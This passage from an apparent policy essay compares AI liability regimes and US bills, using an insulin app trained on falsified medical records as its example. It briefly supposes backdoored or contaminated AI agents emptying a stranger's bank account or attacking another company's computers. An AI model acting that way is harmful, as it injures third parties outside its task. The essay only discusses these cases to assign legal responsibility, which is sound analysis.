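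The Directive exempts free models that developers release outside a commercial activity, which removes the developers' liability risk but also their reason to filter the training data. If only the integrators are liable, they may end up paying for the twenty tests. Publishing the training data along with the weights partly solves this, because buyers can then inspect the data. Outsiders could find the illegal images in LAION-5B because the dataset was open, but they found them only after other companies had trained models on them.

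Under a negligence rule, a developer could in principle still pay for the filter and release the model. If it is liable only when it fails to filter, it can spend $100,000 on the filter and publish the model without further risk of liability. But reasonable care is hard to define. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that developers can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model than to an open one. A claimant could therefore argue that releasing the weights was itself careless, and a cautious developer might keep them private.

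It is unclear how many developers would respond this way. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a related choice, in which a developer avoids regulatory costs if its model is open enough. It finds that without such rules, developers of stronger models tend to keep them closed because they can earn more by charging for access. Whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of openness changes a developer's decision depends on how good its model already is. By the same reasoning, a liability exemption might persuade few developers of the strongest models to open them, because they would give up too much income. The paper does not consider injuries or lawsuits, so this inference is tentative.

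If developers in one country withdrew their models, integrators might also switch to others without making their products safer. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become important suppliers of downloadable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If American and European developers stopped releasing weights for fear of lawsuits, the German firm could build its app on a Chinese model instead. The firm would be just as liable to the patient but might find it harder to recover anything from the developer.

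## Proposals for who should bear the loss

People who want to change AI liability law disagree about which firm should pay for harm caused by contaminated data or weights. Some would hold the developer liable first, others the integrator or the data supplier, and some would divide the loss or pay it from a common fund. They also disagree about whether the injured person should have to prove that anyone was careless. Several US bills propose answers to these questions, and California has already settled a small part of them.

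### The developer, which controls the model

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that the non-profit offers to US state legislatures. Its findings give two reasons for holding developers liable. Developers of the most capable models are in the best position to prevent harm because they have almost exclusive access to the training data, test results and control mechanisms. They also use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the model. The insulin example fits this description, since the German firm never saw the medical records.

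The argument for strict liability assumes that developers know how to prevent the harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that strict liability pushes a firm to use its superior knowledge, because it must otherwise pay for the harm. If developers know of no affordable precaution, the liability is only a penalty. That may be true of a backdoor that no known method can detect, but a developer can compare a sample of medical records with the originals, or buy from a vendor that has done so. Even when liability is only a penalty, it raises the price of a risky product and compensates the patient.

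Developers who could be held liable for their customers' bad designs might refuse to supply companies that make medical apps, as DuPont did with implant makers. Making developers pay only for flaws in the model itself would reduce that risk, because they would not have to insure against those designs.

### The integrator, which chose the use

The German firm chose to use a general-purpose model to recommend insulin doses. It knew who would use the app and could have limited the dose. It can also include the cost of claims in the app's price. These are good reasons to make it pay even though the error came from elsewhere.

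However, the firm could not inspect the training data, and 20 integrators testing for the same flaw would spend far more than one developer filtering it out. Defenders of integrator liability can answer that the firm only had to contain the flaw, not find it, or refuse to build on a model whose developer would not vouch for the data. If no developer would vouch for it, perhaps no firm should have sold an insulin app.

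That answer works for a large overdose, which a dose limit would stop. For a smaller error, the integrator would be paying for something it had little chance of preventing. The argument therefore supports holding the integrator and the developer both liable better than it supports holding only the integrator liable.

### The data supplier, where the flaw began

The vendor sold the false records and could have corrected them more cheaply than anyone else. Making it liable would also remove a possible way for AI companies to avoid liability. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence but often not for that of independent contractors. Choi warns that AI companies might therefore classify the people who compile and clean large datasets as contractors, and outsource as much of the work as they can.

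The main difficulty is that a vendor's liability could far exceed what it earned from the sale. A vendor that earned €50,000 from a dataset might owe millions for injuries caused by products it had never heard of, and many vendors could not pay. If an anonymous attacker planted the documents on the web, there is no vendor to sue.

A narrower rule would apply only to vendors that sell data as accurate for a stated use, such as medicine. These vendors would know the danger and could charge for it or insure against it. But the patient would still need another defendant whenever the vendor was unknown or insolvent. Supplier liability is therefore more useful for helping the developer recover damages it has paid than as the patient's main claim.

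### Shares in proportion to contribution

Martin Hilbert, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that every AI output results from decisions by several parties, and that each should pay according to how much its decisions contributed to the harm. He divides the decisions into layers: choosing what the system should optimise, training it, deploying it, using it and watching for harm afterwards. At each layer, a court would consider whether the party made a deliberate choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear.

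Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of a die sets the odds but not the result of any roll. Similarly, the developer in the insulin example did not choose the wrong dose, but its choice of data and training methods affected how likely such an error was.

This is hard to turn into percentages. The patient would have escaped injury if the vendor had checked its records, if the developer had filtered them, or if the German firm had set a tight enough dose limit. Each omission accounts for the whole injury, so their causal contributions would add up to 300%. Hilbert accepts that the layers depend on one another and that courts cannot simply multiply their probabilities. He would have courts divide the loss under the ordinary rules on comparative fault and keep joint and several liability for indivisible harm.

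He also suggests borrowing from the US Superfund law on polluted land, under which a contributor must show that it owes less. That law is harsher than the word "proportional" implies, because a company that cannot prove a reasonable basis for dividing the damage may have to pay for the whole clean-up.

Proportional shares protect the patient best if they apply only between the firms. If each firm owes the patient no more than its own share, an insolvent firm's share goes unpaid, as in the Florida example. Dividing the loss by cause can also leave an integrator with a share too small to make testing worthwhile.

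### A pooled fund

A fund could pay the patient before anyone decides which firm introduced the error. Hilbert describes two American models. One taxes every dose of vaccine to fund a compensation programme that presumes causation in some cases. The other requires all nuclear operators to pay into a common pool. The vaccine programme makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could pay while experts were still arguing over a model's training data, even if the German firm had gone bankrupt.

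A flat levy, however, weakens developers' incentive to take care. Suppose 100 developers contribute equally to a fund, and one of them can spend $100,000 on a filter that prevents $6 million of harm. The filter would reduce that developer's own contribution by only $60,000, so the developer would not buy it. The fund could charge more to developers with worse records, or recover money from careless ones, but someone would still have to investigate who was responsible, although the patient would already have been paid.

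A fund also needs rules for which injuries it covers. If those rules made it too easy to presume that an app was responsible, an AI fund would compensate people for skipped meals that the app may not have caused. Vaccine injuries are easier to define in advance because the products are few and change slowly. Hilbert proposes pooled funds to supplement fault-based liability, not replace it. That seems sensible for AI, because a fund on its own would give developers little reason to filter out harmful content.

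### Negligence instead of product liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against foundation model developers, partly because product liability does not cover everything a developer does. A developer might use a model only internally, give a few partners private access to it, or guard the weights so badly that a thief copies them. If a contaminated agent damaged another company's computers during internal use, the developer would not have sold a defective product, but it could still have been careless. This argument is weaker in the insulin example, because the German firm did sell an app.

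Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law so that developers owe a duty of care to people who suffer economic or emotional injury because a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. A backdoored agent that emptied a stranger's bank account would be a clear case, since the same act by a person would be theft. Ordinary negligence law often does not compensate for such a loss.

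The other change is a malfunction rule, similar to one that already exists in product liability. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan offers this rule in answer to the common objection that claimants cannot prove what went wrong inside a model. For example, a patient whom a model advised to take 60 units of insulin instead of six could reach a jury with that recommendation as the only evidence of carelessness.

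Even if the case reached a jury, the developer could show that it had sampled the records, tested the model and done everything a careful company would do. If the jury agreed, the patient would receive nothing from the developer. A recommendation of eight units might not even trigger the malfunction rule, because its error is less obvious. Whether negligence is preferable therefore depends largely on who should bear the cost of mistakes that reasonable care does not prevent. Ramakrishnan counts the models' benefits to people who never pay for them as a reason to prefer negligence.

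Choi prefers negligence for a different reason. He objects that AI law focuses on the technology and lets the people who build it avoid scrutiny. Under negligence, a court considers how engineers designed, tested and maintained the system. The court would judge an unpaid hobbyist by the same standard as a paid expert, but it might expect more knowledge from someone who designs models than from someone who cleans the data.

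In the insulin patient's case, this would focus the trial on who chose the vendor, what they checked and whether other competent teams would have done more. Choi thinks reasonable care may be hard to define while methods are changing quickly. He suggests that courts might apply the standard they use for doctors and lawyers, who are generally not negligent if they follow an accepted practice in their profession. Expert witnesses would have to describe the industry's actual practices in public.

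That standard is weak because an entire industry can have bad habits. If no developer checks the medical records it buys, following custom would protect all of them. Choi responds that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices without expert evidence, and that regulators could publish lists of such practices, as they have begun to do in cybersecurity. This approach might hold a developer liable for training on records it knew to be false, but probably not for merely failing to check them.

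Choi also criticises product liability for treating a product as finished on release, which may encourage AI companies to disclaim responsibility for what happens afterwards. The Directive partly avoids this problem by keeping manufacturers liable while they control updates. Product liability is also closer to negligence than it sounds because, as Choi notes, American courts now decide most product cases using ideas of reasonableness. The two still differ most over manufacturing defects, which gives the insulin patient another reason to allege one.

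### The case against expanding liability

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball argues that many successful American technologies, including rocket launches and social media, developed with some protection from lawsuits. He fears that broad liability could halt the growth of the software industry. But he does not think AI companies can rely on the existing protection, because judges can extend liability without a new law.

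Ball considers two compromises. In one, developers accept a regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. In the other, companies or a standards body agree on good practices, and a developer that follows them is safe from lawsuits. A developer could ignore the practices if it had found a better method, but it would then take the risk itself.

His more ambitious idea is to replace much of tort law with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each commercial use. A florist might get generous cover from a developer and a hospital much less, because mistakes in a hospital cost more. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish information about their models. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

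A reader of the essay raised the most serious problem with this, which is that an injured third party has no contract with the developer. Ball had suggested that the contracts could compensate bystanders, but bystanders take no part in the negotiation, and both companies save money by promising them little. The insulin patient is hardly better off, having accepted the German firm's terms with no say in its contract with the developer. Lawmakers could solve this by setting generous enough minimum terms, but the contract would then work much like the liability rule it replaced.

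For catastrophes, Ball suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's instead of relying on contracts. He believes that managers tend to ignore very large and unlikely losses, so the threat of liability has only a weak effect on them. On this point he is close to Hilbert, who wants more accountability for AI companies. Contrary to a remark in Ball's essay, the Directive applies to AI systems, so Europe may soon provide evidence on his fears about innovation.

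### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to bring product liability claims over them. Plaintiffs would no longer have to persuade a judge that an AI system is a product. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

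The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party. A deployer takes on a developer's liability mainly if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The German firm is a deployer because it operates its app for patients, and it would probably also count as a developer of the app because it built it. The clinic only recommended the app, so it would probably be neither.

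Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose products are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from civil claims over a model's errors if it had published technical information about the model and explained the model's known limitations to the professionals. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or failed to keep that information up to date. The bill's premise is that professionals exercise independent judgement and already owe their clients a duty of care.

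The immunity probably would not apply in the insulin example, because the patient, not a doctor, used the app to choose a dose. If a doctor at the clinic had entered the readings and prescribed the recommended dose, the developer might be immune. The patient could then sue the doctor but would lose if a careful doctor would also have trusted the app. Better documentation would not help much with contamination, because a developer cannot list a flaw it has not discovered.

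### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill treats the developer of a "frontier" model as its manufacturer, even if another firm has done routine fine-tuning. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or other serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control. The developer avoids liability only if it proves that someone altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee and that the alteration caused the harm.

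The German firm's fine-tuning would therefore not protect the developer. The bill excludes models designed and deployed only for a single well-defined task, and the firm might argue that its dosing model is one of these. The patient could reply that the underlying foundation model is still general-purpose.

If the model is defective, developers, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A defendant might argue that those words limit its liability to its own share, but that reading would leave "jointly" with little meaning. The firms would divide the loss among themselves according to their causal contribution, their part in creating the defect, their access to information and how close their actions were to the harm. The developer's access to the training data would count against it, and the missing dose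 limit would count against the German firm.

The definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses a frontier model, which, taken literally, would include the patient. The list of liable parties does not include data suppliers, so the vendor of the records would again avoid liability unless the patient had a claim under other law.

The bill would prevent the developer from enforcing a contract that requires the German firm to reimburse it. It is less clear whether a cap on what the developer owes the firm would still be enforceable. Another clause voids terms that waive or limit claims under the bill, but it might cover only terms about which court hears a claim and which law applies.

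Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could infer that they would have counted against the developer. This inference goes further than the Directive's rule on withheld evidence because it also covers tests that the developer never ran. The bill would apply to any injury that occurred after it took effect, even if the model was released earlier, which avoids the EU's problem with foundation models released before December 2026.

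In a July summary, Future of Life Institute (2026) also proposes a separate strict liability law. The law would allow class actions, prohibit forced arbitration and give injured people six years to sue after discovering an injury. Neither text has legal force unless a state legislature adopts it.

### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts in Congress

Three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger rules. On 2 December, Targeted News Service carried the sponsors' announcement of a discussion draft.

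Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the draft concerns safety rules for the most advanced models, but that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That description closely fits a backdoored agent that attacks another company's computers, but it fits the insulin example poorly, because the app displayed a number and its own user acted on it. The German firm might argue that the patient was a customer, not a third party. The patient could reply that they were a third party to the developer, which sold them nothing, but they might still have to argue that displaying a dose is an action. Hashim and colleagues criticise the draft for delaying most of its measures by 18 months.

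Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

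According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its final wording, it could give the insulin patient a federal standard of care but remove a stronger claim under state law.

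Federal bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the German firm nor the developer could defend against a Californian claim by arguing that the model had chosen the dose by itself.

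The law does not remove other defences. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The German firm can therefore blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the missing dose limit. AB 316 ensures that a court discusses the companies' decisions, but it does not determine how the companies should share the loss.

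### The insulin example under each text

The table assumes that each proposal has become law where the patient lives, that the error came from accidentally false medical records, and that the patient followed the app's advice with no doctor involved. "Existing law" means the state's ordinary rules on product liability and negligence.

| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | American developer | German firm | Data vendor |
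|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not law | Pays if its model was defective or it was careless | Probably pays as the developer of a defective app | Probably only under existing law |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, not law | Existing law, because no professional used the app | Existing law | Existing law |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Model for state legislatures, no legal force | Pays up to the whole loss if the model was defective | Pays up to the whole loss as a deployer if its conduct was a proximate cause | Existing law |
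| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Pays if displaying a wrong dose counts as an action against a third party | Probably existing law | Probably existing law |
| AB 316 | Law in California | Existing law, but cannot blame the model's autonomy | Existing law, but cannot blame the model's autonomy | Existing law |
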